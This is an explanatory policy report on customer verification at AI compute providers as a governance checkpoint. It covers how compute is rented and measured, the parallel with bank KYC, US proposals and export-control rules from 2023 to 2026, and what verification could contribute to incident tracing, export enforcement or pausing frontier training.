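# Customer verification at compute providers as a checkpoint for AI governance

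## What it means for a compute provider to verify its customers

Customer verification means asking who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants a service for, and then checking the answers. Banks call this know-your-customer, or KYC. Since 2023 researchers, companies and lawmakers have proposed that firms renting out computing power for AI do the same, at least for their largest customers. The aim is to let governments know who could train a frontier model, which is one of the most capable models of its time and usually one of those that took the most computing power to make.

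"Compute" means computing power and the hardware that supplies it. A compute provider is a firm that gives others access to compute, usually a cloud company or the operator of a rented data center. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) allows for a wider definition that includes technology companies running AI on their own chips. Most providers sell infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer rents servers, storage and networking remotely and runs its own software on them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) excludes services that offer a ready-made model, so someone who pays for a chatbot is not a compute customer in this sense.

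### How developers rent compute

The smallest rentals are on demand. A customer opens an account, starts a server with one or more AI chips, and pays for the time it runs, which providers meter in intervals from seconds to hours.

A customer that needs many chips working together reserves a cluster. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells such reservations for short projects. According to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*, a customer can book up to 64 servers in one block and 256 in total, up to eight weeks ahead, and AWS places the machines close together on a fast network. When the service launched, AWS (2023) equated 64 servers with 512 chips, so the maximum of 256 servers would have 2,048. A reservation can last up to 182 days, according to AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*.

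Larger customers sign multi-year contracts. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI, also offers on-demand access, but most of its revenue comes from "take-or-pay" contracts, which require customers to pay for the agreed capacity even if they don't use it. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* puts the average length of these contracts at about five years and counts nine of the ten leading model providers as customers. CoreWeave also borrows against these contracts, and its customers' credit quality helps lower the cost of the loans. It therefore has a commercial reason to know its biggest customers well, regardless of regulation.

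At the largest scale, one customer uses a whole site. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes a Texas campus that by November 2026 held the equivalent of about 1.02 million Nvidia H100s, a chip commonly used as a unit of computing capacity. Oracle owns the chips, OpenAI uses them, and the developer Crusoe has been building the campus. Fortune (2026) reported that Crusoe would put up two more buildings next door with Microsoft. A law that places a duty on "the compute provider" must specify which of these companies it covers. Oracle is the natural candidate in Abilene, since it controls the chips.

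Some customers rent compute through a reseller. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft obtains some compute from smaller cloud companies and rents it out to its own customers. The smaller company then has a contract with Microsoft but not with whoever runs software on the chips.

Some AI developers rarely rent compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI in a separate group because their parent companies typically allocate them computing capacity.

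### What customers do with compute, and how to count it

In training, a model learns from a large dataset. Fine-tuning refines the trained model, usually on much less data. Inference is running the model to produce outputs, and the compute it takes depends on how many copies run and how fast. The same rented chips can do all three, so a provider cannot be sure what an order is for from its size alone.

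The unit for counting compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip or cluster works, while the total number of FLOP measures how much computation went into a model. Cloud companies normally bill by the chip-hour, meaning one chip for one hour. Egan and Heim point out that a provider can convert chip-hours into FLOP without looking at what the customer is doing.

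Take a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which a US executive order of 2023 set a reporting duty. Epoch AI's figures imply that an H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or half that on the 16-bit numbers common in training. Chips rarely reach their peak; Heim and colleagues assume 34 percent of it. One chip-hour then yields

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.34 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP,

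and the whole run takes about 82 million chip-hours. That is roughly 38,000 H100s for 90 days. A customer holding the largest AWS reservation described above, 2,048 H100s for 182 days, would get to about a ninth of the total. The Abilene campus could finish in a little over three days, if all its chips could work on one job at the same efficiency.

The conversion gives the provider a rough upper limit on the size of any single training run. The customer may have split the hours among many small jobs or left chips idle. The customer may also have rented more chips elsewhere, which the provider's records would not show.

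### What banks do, and the same steps at a cloud company

In the United States, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) oversees customer verification at banks. FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* lists four core duties: verify the customer, verify the people behind a company, understand the purpose of the relationship, and keep monitoring it to report suspicious transactions. The table splits these duties into six steps and shows the counterparts that Egan and Heim suggest for compute.

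| Step | At a bank | At a compute provider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify | Collect a name, date of birth, address and identification number | Collect the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and tax number |
| Verify | Check identity documents, or compare the details with other sources | Check the details against government registries at home and abroad |
| Find beneficial owners | Name each person who owns 25 percent or more, and one person who controls the company | Name the owners and key personnel; where relevant, look into anyone subletting the compute |
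| Assess risk | Build a profile from the nature and purpose of the account | Ask what the compute is for; check sanctions and export-control lists, foreign ties and unclear funding |
| Monitor | Compare deposits and transfers with the profile | Compare the amount and pattern of use with the stated project |
| Report | Report suspicious transactions to the government | Report customers that match a high-risk profile set by the government |

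The third step is to identify the customer's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately control a company or own a large share of it, because criminals can hide behind one or more companies. In an example from FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), Betty owns 20 percent of the customer through one company and 16⅔ percent through another. Neither stake reaches the 25 percent threshold, but together they make 36⅔ percent, so the bank must record her. At most four people can each own at least a quarter of a company, so the bank records between one and five names, including the person in control.

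The bank does not have to investigate whether the customer's list of owners is complete. It may rely on what the customer's representative declares, unless it knows of facts that call the declaration into doubt. It must verify that the people on the list are who they are said to be, but a photocopied driver's license can be enough. This is weaker than the word "verification" suggests, and a cloud company that copied the standard rule would mostly catch careless liars. For customers who are actively hiding, Heim and colleagues point to enhanced due diligence, the deeper checks that financial firms use for risky clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on a customer or its owners. Checking every account this way would be unworkable, but few customers can rent a frontier-scale cluster.

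Banks also have considerable discretion over how thoroughly they check customers. FinCEN prescribes no risk categories and no schedule for updating files, and for a low-risk customer the type of account may be explanation enough. Since February 2026, a bank no longer has to check a company's owners again each time the company opens another account. It can limit these checks to when the company opens its first account, when the bank has reason to doubt what it was told, and when its own risk procedures call for one. In April 2026, FinCEN proposed a broader reform meant to let institutions put more of their resources into higher risks. Companies listed on the main US exchanges are exempt from the ownership check because they already disclose similar information. If a compute scheme had the same exemption, a small cloud company renting chips to Microsoft would not have to check Microsoft's ownership.

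The parallel with banking is weaker in two places. The first is that FinCEN does not categorically require a bank to identify its customer's customers, even when the customer is a financial institution. If a cloud company followed the same rule and sold through resellers, it could complete every check and still not know who is using its chips. The second, in the last row of the table, is that banks look for signs of crimes such as money laundering, whereas renting large numbers of chips is ordinary business, so the government has to specify what should worry a provider. One sign Egan and Heim suggest is a request for far more compute than developers typically use for current cutting-edge models.

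### What a provider's records show

A provider learns much of this through normal business. It has a contract with the customer, knows who pays, and must know which chips the customer had and for how many hours to bill correctly. Heim and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of large and small providers and talked to companies in the industry. They found that providers also routinely record a cluster's power draw and the traffic between its machines to keep the service running properly, and that some record how heavily each chip is used.

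Customers can fake much of the identity information in these records, such as names, billing addresses and the network addresses they connect from, but they can hardly alter the record of the chips and hours they used. A provider without KYC therefore has a good idea of how much compute an account used but a poorer one of who was behind it, so verification adds most to the provider's knowledge of identity.

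Providers do not normally see a customer's code or data. Their terms generally bar them from looking, except to keep the system running or when the law requires it, and some sell "confidential computing" services designed to make access technically impossible. Providers therefore find it hard to establish what a customer is using the chips for. They can ask, but Egan and Heim concede that they would struggle to check the answer, since both training and inference can use huge numbers of chips.

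Indirect clues help somewhat. Tens of thousands of chips on a fast internal network, running at a steady load with little outside traffic, look more like a large training run than a service answering users. Classifiers built on technical data from more than 3,000 jobs have distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues report this result but doubt it would carry over to commercial data centers, because the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware, and nobody was trying to disguise a job. An error rate of 5 percent may also be too high when a false alarm means reporting a customer to a regulator.

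### The central claim

The case for verifying customers at the compute provider is that few actors need frontier-scale compute, many of them rent it, and the provider can find out who they are. Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate of compute use by the top frontier developers covered five companies. Supply is also concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Of the five developers, OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their compute from the big cloud companies. The other three have parent companies to supply them, so a rule about customers would miss them unless it also covered in-house use. Epoch AI also judged in May 2026 that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier labs, so a provider that knows its large customers still has to work out which of them are training frontier models.

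### The decisions a designer has to make

Anyone drawing up a scheme has to settle these questions, and the early answers narrow the later ones:

1. What is the check for: enforcing export controls, spotting dangerous development at home, or leaving a trail for investigators after an accident?
2. Where should it sit: at the sale of chips, at the cloud provider, at the developer, or at the service that offers the finished model?
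3. Do developers train frontier models on rented compute often enough for a check on tenants to catch them?
4. Do the actors who worry governments rent at that scale?
5. Which providers and customers should the scheme cover, resellers and in-house users included, and what should providers ask?
6. How much compute should move a customer into a higher tier of scrutiny?
7. Should fine-tuning and inference count, or only training?
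8. Which checks can a company make, and which need a government's information or powers?
9. What should happen to a provider that fails to check?
10. Is the result worth its cost in privacy, given the ways around it?

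## How the proposals and rules developed from 2023 to 2026

US officials have based each of their rules on a legal power that Congress gave them for another purpose, and that power has largely determined which customers the rule covers. In 2024, the Commerce Department used emergency powers over foreign transactions to propose that cloud companies identify their foreign customers. In November 2026, it used export-control law to restrict what data centers abroad may rent to Chinese companies. The customer verification that researchers proposed in 2023 was broader than either measure.

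### The proposals of 2023

In January 2021, Executive Order 13984 told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to verify their foreign customers' identities. The order was a cybersecurity measure aimed at hackers who rented American servers for their attacks, and it did not address AI training.

Microsoft applied the idea to AI in May 2023, in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. It proposed that governments license the developers of highly capable models and the operators of the data centers that run them. It also proposed a principle called "KY3C", for knowing one's cloud, customers and content. A developer would have to know which cloud its model ran on. In sensitive uses, the company that dealt directly with the customer, whether the developer, the application seller or the cloud operator, would have to know that customer.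 Labels would identify AI-generated content to the public.

Microsoft's customer check mainly covered people using a finished model. A group renting thousands of chips to train a new one would have encountered the licensing system first. Licensing would also have been easier for Microsoft than for a small cloud company, since the paperwork costs a large firm relatively little.

Researchers also raised customer verification with the British government, in a submission to its review of the country's future compute needs. A much more detailed version came in October 2023 from Egan and Heim, who asked the US government to do four things:

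1. Set a compute threshold, and keep adjusting it, so that the scheme catches high-risk frontier development and leaves other customers alone.
2. Tell compute providers what records to keep and which high-risk customers to report.
3. Build the capacity inside government to design the scheme with industry, run it and enforce it.
4. Work with other countries on matching rules, so that the scheme stays effective over the long term.

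These measures only work together. A threshold goes out of date as chips and training methods improve, so the government must be able to revise it. Reports are of little use to an office that lacks the expertise to interpret them. If only the United States requires checks, customers can avoid them by renting compute in another country.

Egan and Heim also argued that renting out compute gives a government finer control than selling chips does. Once a manufacturer has sold a chip, officials have little say over how the buyer uses it, whereas a provider can limit how much compute a customer gets and cut off access at any time. They wanted one scheme to both oversee frontier AI development and close loopholes in export controls, but the US government took up the two goals separately.

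### The 2023 executive order and what came of it

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It required developers to tell the government about their own training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and anyone with a very large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. Cloud companies would report only on foreign customers.

The division reflected the laws available. For the developers' reports, the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. For the cloud companies' reports, it built on the 2021 order, which rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. That act covers transactions in which foreigners have an interest, so a cloud company would not have had to report on an American startup, however many chips the startup rented.

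The Commerce Department's proposed rule, published in January 2024, would have required every US provider of IaaS to run a written customer identification program and ensure that its foreign resellers did the same. For each foreign customer, the provider would have collected a name, an address, the means and source of payment, an email address, a telephone number and the network addresses the customer connected from. It would then have verified the identity of the customer and any beneficial owners. The provider would also have had to certify its program to Commerce every year. If it knew that a foreign customer was training a large AI model that could help in malicious cyber activity, it would have had to report the transaction within 15 days.

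Compared with Egan and Heim's plan, Commerce's proposal covered too many small customers and too few large ones. Its identification requirement had no compute threshold, so it applied even to a student abroad renting one small server. Providers can't tell who is foreign without asking, so they would have had to question American customers as well. Yet an American company could have trained the largest model in the world on rented chips without its provider having to report anything. The requirement to report training runs also depended on what a model might be able to do, which is hard to judge for a provider that doesn't see its customers' code or data. Commerce planned to address this by publishing technical conditions for identifying the models of concern.

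The comment period ended in April 2024, and the Biden administration left office the following January without issuing a final rule.

While the proposal was open for comment, Heim and colleagues published *Governing Through the Cloud*, which proposed that providers not only check customers' identities but also secure models, keep records, verify what customers do and help enforce the rules. The paper was about regulating AI generally, so its proposals covered domestic as well as foreign customers.

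California came closest to enacting a duty of that kind. Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have required operators of very large clusters to check customers who used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. Operators would have had to record the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut down the customer's work promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53, the narrower law he signed a year later, puts its safety duties on developers and does not include the customer check.

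### The move to export controls

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. This ended the developers' reporting duty and removed the basis for the planned reports on foreign training runs. He left the 2021 order in place, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, took the lead.

Five days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It revised the controls on advanced chips and added one on the weights of certain closed models (the numbers a model learns in training). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule would have sorted the world into tiers for chip licensing. After protests from industry and allied governments,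 BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The law firm notes that companies were then unsure which parts of the rule still mattered, since some parts had only restated older guidance.

Even before the Diffusion Rule, export controls covered the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad but not the rental of computing capacity. Since November 2023, a seller has needed a license to export advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company taking delivery is in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repeated this in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that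 providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations. BIS reaffirmed the opinion in 2014. A seller therefore needed a license to export a cluster to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, but the subsidiary could rent the same cluster without one.

Some firms made a business of renting computing power to large Chinese technology companies. Megaspeed International did so from data centers it set up in Southeast Asia and filled with Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026).

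BIS first made customer verification a condition of some direct sales in a January 15 rule on exporting certain chips to China (Federal Register, 2026). The company receiving the chips must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorized parties from using them remotely. Other conditions limit the volume of shipments to China and require a third-party laboratory to examine every shipment before it leaves the United States.

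### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on November 16, 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, which means it applies while the agency takes comments and considers changes. Comments are due by January 19, 2027.

The rule adds a section to the export regulations, 15 CFR 744.24, that requires a license for some shipments of advanced chips based on what a data center will do with them. The requirement applies when the exporter has "knowledge" that the data center will provide a significant volume of compute to a company from an embargoed country. It also covers reexports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country. The rule does not redefine cloud access as an export, and Wiley therefore concludes that it materially narrows the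 2009 position but does not entirely overturn it.

If a server maker sells 2,000 H100s to an operator in Japan, knowing that the operator will rent half of them to a Chinese company, the server maker needs a license before it ships. If the operator instead starts with Japanese customers and signs the Chinese company a year later, the change of use triggers the license requirement, which falls on the operator or whoever else makes the transfer. Morrison Foerster points out that this applies even if the company now holding the chips had no part in the original sale. Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the requirement, because this control lacks the exemption that US export rules often give foreign products with only a small share of American content.

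In the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer knowledge when a company consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them, so a chip seller that never asks whom a data center serves is taking a risk. This goes beyond the banking model. The exporter has to consider its customer's tenants, and the data center has to consider anyone its tenants resell to, because the rule covers "direct or indirect access".

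The rule covers companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or in Country Group D:5, which contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. It applies regardless of where the customer signs the contract or connects from. This test is simpler than one based on beneficial ownership, but it leaves unclear how to treat companies run from Singapore with mostly Chinese money. The Bureau of Industry and Security partly addresses this by requiring data centers and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence" on customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries.

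A "significant" volume means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. Unlike the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order, this limit measures the capacity available to a customer, regardless of how long the customer uses it. It applies whether the chips train models or run them.

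The limit applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster explains that data centers are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Without this rule, an operator could stay below the limit by dividing a Chinese customer's chips among several buildings. But large cloud companies routinely connect their sites, so the firm suggests that they consider serving customers from the listed countries on separate systems. It also lists the limit and the method of adding up sites as key points for comment, so both could still change.

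Data centers that already provided this much compute to such companies before the rule appeared have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Operators that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions". Because their chips are already installed, the restrictions would mostly affect future chip orders. Morrison Foerster also considers some of the rule's assertions about the legality of past rentals contestable, understandably, since BIS had held since 2009 that cloud access was outside the regulations.

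BIS will review applications case by case, so a license may still be granted. BIS also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online store or social network shows its users, reasoning that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption makes sense as policy but is hard to check, because a Chinese social media company could rent a cluster for recommendations and use the same chips to train a language model, and the provider would have trouble telling the difference.

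A second part of the rule requires a license to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the required reports are filed. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. The exemption covers only this part of the rule, so on the rule's wording, an American cloud company that wants to rent a large cluster in Singapore to a Chinese firm still comes under the remote-access control. The rule also formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule.

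The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing and directing the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told The Wall Street Journal that this was unprecedented and that Commerce had resisted publication "to the bitter end", as TechSpot reported. If McGuire is right, the rule's practical effect is hard to predict, because it depends heavily on how willingly BIS enforces the rule and how it handles license applications.

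### Pending bills

The House of Representatives had already backed a more direct approach in mid-January 2026, when it passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). The bill would let the government control remote access itself under export-control law. This would matter most for chips inside the United States, because the November rule depends on an export, a reexport or a transfer abroad and so seems not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The House vote alone did not make the bill law.

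Three broader AI proposals were before Congress in early December 2026, and none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some harms their models cause. The main provisions of all three cover developers and their models and do not include customer verification by compute providers.

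### What providers have to do now

A provider's duties under the export rules depend mainly on where its chips are. An operator outside the United States must find out where its larger customers and their parent companies are headquartered, who owns or controls them, and whether they pass compute on to others. It must also monitor for changes, and it needs a license before taking on new business that would put it over the limit for companies from the listed countries. A provider whose chips and customers are all in the United States has no comparable duty to verify its customers, even if one rents enough compute to train a frontier model. It may still check them for commercial reasons or to comply with sanctions.

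| | Egan and Heim's proposal, 2023 | Commerce proposal, 2024 | Rule in force since November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customers covered | Anyone above the compute threshold | Foreign customers of US providers and their resellers | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a listed country |
| Trigger | A threshold that tracks frontier development | Any foreign account; certain training runs for the AI report | More than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP |
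| Provider's main duty | Verify, keep records and report high-risk customers | Verify, certify the program yearly and report the training runs | Investigate ownership and obtain a license |
| What the government learns | Which high-risk customers have frontier-scale compute | Which foreign customers are training large models | Which data centers seek to serve companies from listed countries |

The present remote-access rule is stricter than Egan and Heim's plan because it can stop a transaction, while their plan relied first on records and reports. Its limit is also far below frontier scale. But it covers only one of their two purposes. The government gets no regular account of who is renting enough compute to train a frontier model, and the rule doesn't require anyone to report an American, British or Indian customer who reaches that scale.

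The other recommendations have had little more success. The threshold is a fixed number that does not adjust automatically as frontier AI advances, though the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change it by amending the rule. With other countries, BIS relies more on pressure than on common standards. It plans to watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip licensing.

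## Deciding what the verification is for

A government could have at least seven reasons for wanting to know who rents large amounts of compute, and these reasons call for different records. To enforce export controls, a provider needs to verify a customer's name and owner before giving the customer access to any chips. To trace an accident, investigators need a log, which the provider may keep for years without anyone opening it. A designer who doesn't choose between these purposes will probably copy the forms banks use, which cover ownership thoroughly but have no field for computing power.

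An example order can show the differences. A company new to its provider asks for 20,000 H100s for 90 days. That is 43 million chip-hours, or about 5.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the 34 percent efficiency used earlier, which is roughly half the 10²⁶ threshold in the 2023 executive order.

### What each purpose requires

The most modest aim is to list who is training frontier models. The provider records the verified customer and its owners, the number and type of chips, the dates, and what the customer plans to use the chips for. Identity alone wouldn't show the government which cloud customers are training these models. Quarterly reports would probably be frequent enough, since frontier training runs last months.

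The company in the example would not appear on a list that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP. It could then rent the same number of chips from a second provider for another 90 days, finish a run above that level, and still not appear. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate at which a customer can compute as well as the total. The 20,000 chips have a peak rate of about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. The 2023 order asked for reports only on clusters above 10²⁰, five times that rate. Heim and colleagues accept that this threshold would have missed some clusters capable of frontier training. The cluster in the example would need about 170 days for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

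A government may also want warning of sudden advances in AI capabilities. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield argue in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024) that customer checks at cloud companies could help officials notice such advances and respond sooner. The provider needs each customer's rental history for this, because an order for 20,000 chips is much more significant from a company that rented 500 last year than from one that already rents 100,000. Ownership records are useful here mainly for adding up accounts that belong to the same people. The provider should report the order within days, because a quarterly report could arrive after the training run had ended.

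The provider sees a jump in scale, which is only a proxy for a jump in capability. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield point out that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. The customer in the example could run 10²³ operations in about four hours.

Customer checks can also support duties that the law places on developers. The EU's AI Act sets additional requirements for models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. If the company used all its chips to train one model, it would pass that threshold after 17 days. Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider could withhold the chips until the customer proves that it has notified the government, and could also check what the customer has declared, for example that it is training several small models and no large one. They would accept spot checks for low-risk customers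 and reserve continuous monitoring for riskier ones. If a powerful model appears that nobody has reported training, a regulator could also ask the providers about it.

Knowing a customer's identity only lets the regulator match the customer to a developer's filing. To catch a false filing, the provider needs a good count of the compute the customer used. Estimating it from the bill requires assuming how efficiently the chips ran. Measurements such as the chips' performance counters, memory traffic or power draw give a closer figure. The difference matters near a threshold. If the company ran its chips at 45 percent efficiency, its total would be 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third more than the estimate from the bill.

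Export controls depend most on the customer's identity. Before it hands over the chips, the provider needs the facts about headquarters, ownership and resale that the November 2026 rule depends on, and it has to notice if those facts change later. It also needs to know the size of the order, which in the example is about 26 times the rule's limit, but what the customer computes hardly matters. A bank's procedures fit this purpose better than they fit any of the others.

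Refusing a customer or cutting it off takes little extra data. The provider must know which accounts belong to the customer, and it already has the means to shut them down. It can also take milder steps, such as stopping one job or reducing the number of chips. The harder part is legal authority. In 2024, Heim and colleagues found no explicit US power to make a provider stop a customer, foreign or domestic, from training a frontier model that somebody might misuse later. They call for formal rules on who may use compute at a given scale, a channel between regulators and providers, and a way to appeal. The channel has to work within hours or days because developers save copies of a model as training proceeds, and a company that loses access on day 80 of 90 may already have most of what it wanted.

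If the purpose is to trace incidents, the provider can collect data slowly but must keep it for a long time. Investigators need to know who had which machines and when, who paid, and whom to contact. If they start from a machine, they can use the verified identity to find the customer. If they start from a harmful model of unknown origin, they can only use the records to narrow the search to customers who had enough compute in the right period. A model that causes damage may be running on just eight rented chips, and a scheme that covers only frontier-scale customers would have no file on that account.

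Verifying an international agreement is the most demanding purpose, because the other side has to believe the records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task in two. States must check that declared uses of large-scale compute follow the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centers. A provider's records help mainly with detecting undeclared use in known data centers. The customer in the example accounts for 20,000 chips over 90 days, and all the customers together should account for every chip in the building.

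A rival government has little reason to trust those books, because the provider's own government could order them falsified. None of the six methods that Baker and colleagues propose relies on customer verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors such as power meters. Many of these technical tools do not exist yet. The other three methods are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

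### The four roles of a compute provider

Heim and colleagues identify four roles a provider can play for regulators. Most of the seven purposes require more than one role.

| Role | What the provider does | Purposes it mainly serves | Feasibility in 2024, according to Heim and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Securer | Protects models, data and buildings from theft and attack | Supports the others indirectly | Good enough against opportunistic attackers, not against expert ones |
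| Record keeper | Keeps data on customers and their use of compute | Listing frontier developers, warning of jumps, tracing incidents | High, and providers already do much of it |
| Verifier | Checks identity, type of job and amount of compute | Developers' duties, export controls, part of an international agreement | Likely for identity and very large jobs; not possible for code or data without looking at them |
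| Enforcer | Refuses, limits or ends access | Cutting off access, export controls | High for whole accounts; not yet possible for a particular model |

The securer's role matters because someone who steals a finished model gets the result of a frontier training run without ordering the chips, and so avoids every check on large orders. This role has little to do with knowing the customer.

Heim and colleagues treat reporting to the government as separate from all four roles. A provider can keep detailed records and release them only under a warrant, or the law can require it to report every very large run. Heim and colleagues also separate the roles of verifier and enforcer. A regulator may want to cut off a customer because of intelligence the provider has never seen, and a customer that fails a check may deserve a fine rather than a shutdown.

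Of the steps open to a designer, turning the provider from a record keeper into a verifier adds the most work. A record keeper can fill in most of the file on the 20,000 chips from the contract and the bill. A verifier has to decide whether the customer's account of its work is true. Heim and colleagues sketch a process in which the provider could list the hardware configurations it sells that could train a frontier model efficiently, and collect data on what different jobs look like on each of them. It would then ask customers who want those configurations to declare their purpose, compare each declaration with an automated classification of the job, and follow up when the classification is uncertain. This is a good deal of work, but only for a short list of configurations and few customers.

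### What it could add to pacing or a pause

In July 2026, employees of several AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In their statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they argue that society may need "the option to buy time" and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked for "technical and governance tools" in general, which could include customer verification, but they did not mention it by name.

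How useful customer verification would be depends on what pacing means, and Leicht (2026) complained in November, in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, that nobody knows. The most specific outline so far comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier itself.

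Amodei had earlier suggested two ways to do the pacing. One was to limit the compute that companies spend on capabilities research. The other, which Amodei now prefers according to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, is to block models that reach a certain level of capability without matching safeguards. The choice greatly affects the role of providers. Under a limit on compute, their meters would supply much of the evidence, although they would struggle to tell capabilities research from other work. Under a capability threshold, somebody has to test the model, which the provider cannot do from outside. The provider could still tell the agency about a customer that has enough chips for a frontier model and has not come forward for testing. It could also carry out an agency order to block a training run on rented chips.

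A provider can help even less with the speed limit. Amodei suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A model writing code for its successor and a model answering paying customers are both doing inference, and the provider sees busy chips either way. Evaluators with access to the company's internal systems could tell the difference.

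A promise to delay training is easier to check. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that Anthropic has put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. A provider could report whether it had seen a job that looked like a large training run. Anthropic rents from several providers, so one provider's report would be weak evidence, but reports from all of them could be fairly good evidence if they could classify jobs reliably and Anthropic had no large cluster of its own.

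*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most ambitious use, a "pause button" that would let governments halt all training above a compute threshold. Customer verification is one of the mechanisms it would rely on. Cloud companies would verify large customers, document their projects, confirm that they comply with safety rules, log their use, and refuse to provide compute above the threshold to anyone unverified. Regulators would then inspect the records, logs and system configurations.

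If the ceiling were 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure that Al Ramiah and colleagues take from existing regulatory proposals, the provider in the example could act on the day of the order. It could offer the company about 3,800 chips for the 90 days instead of 20,000, or all 20,000 for 17 days. This is the best case for a pause, because a developer that owns its chips places no order, and neither does a group with smuggled ones. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore add a registry of chip production, a record of who holds each chip, export controls and limits built into the hardware. They expect tamper-proof hardware limits to take several years of research. Until then, a pause would depend heavily on inspections and developers' own reports, with customer records as a cross-check on developers that rent their chips.

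### Whether a tool for visibility becomes a tool for control

Critics can object that a government that collects customers' names will eventually decide who may use compute. The pause proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues gives them some support. Al Ramiah and colleagues class customer verification as a way to gain visibility, but they also have providers turn customers away and suggest tying verification to licenses. American policy has moved in a similar direction. The 2021 order on foreign cloud customers was aimed at hackers, but within three years it was the basis for proposed reports on AI training. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, who favor governing compute, warn that doing so can infringe civil liberties and entrench those already in power.

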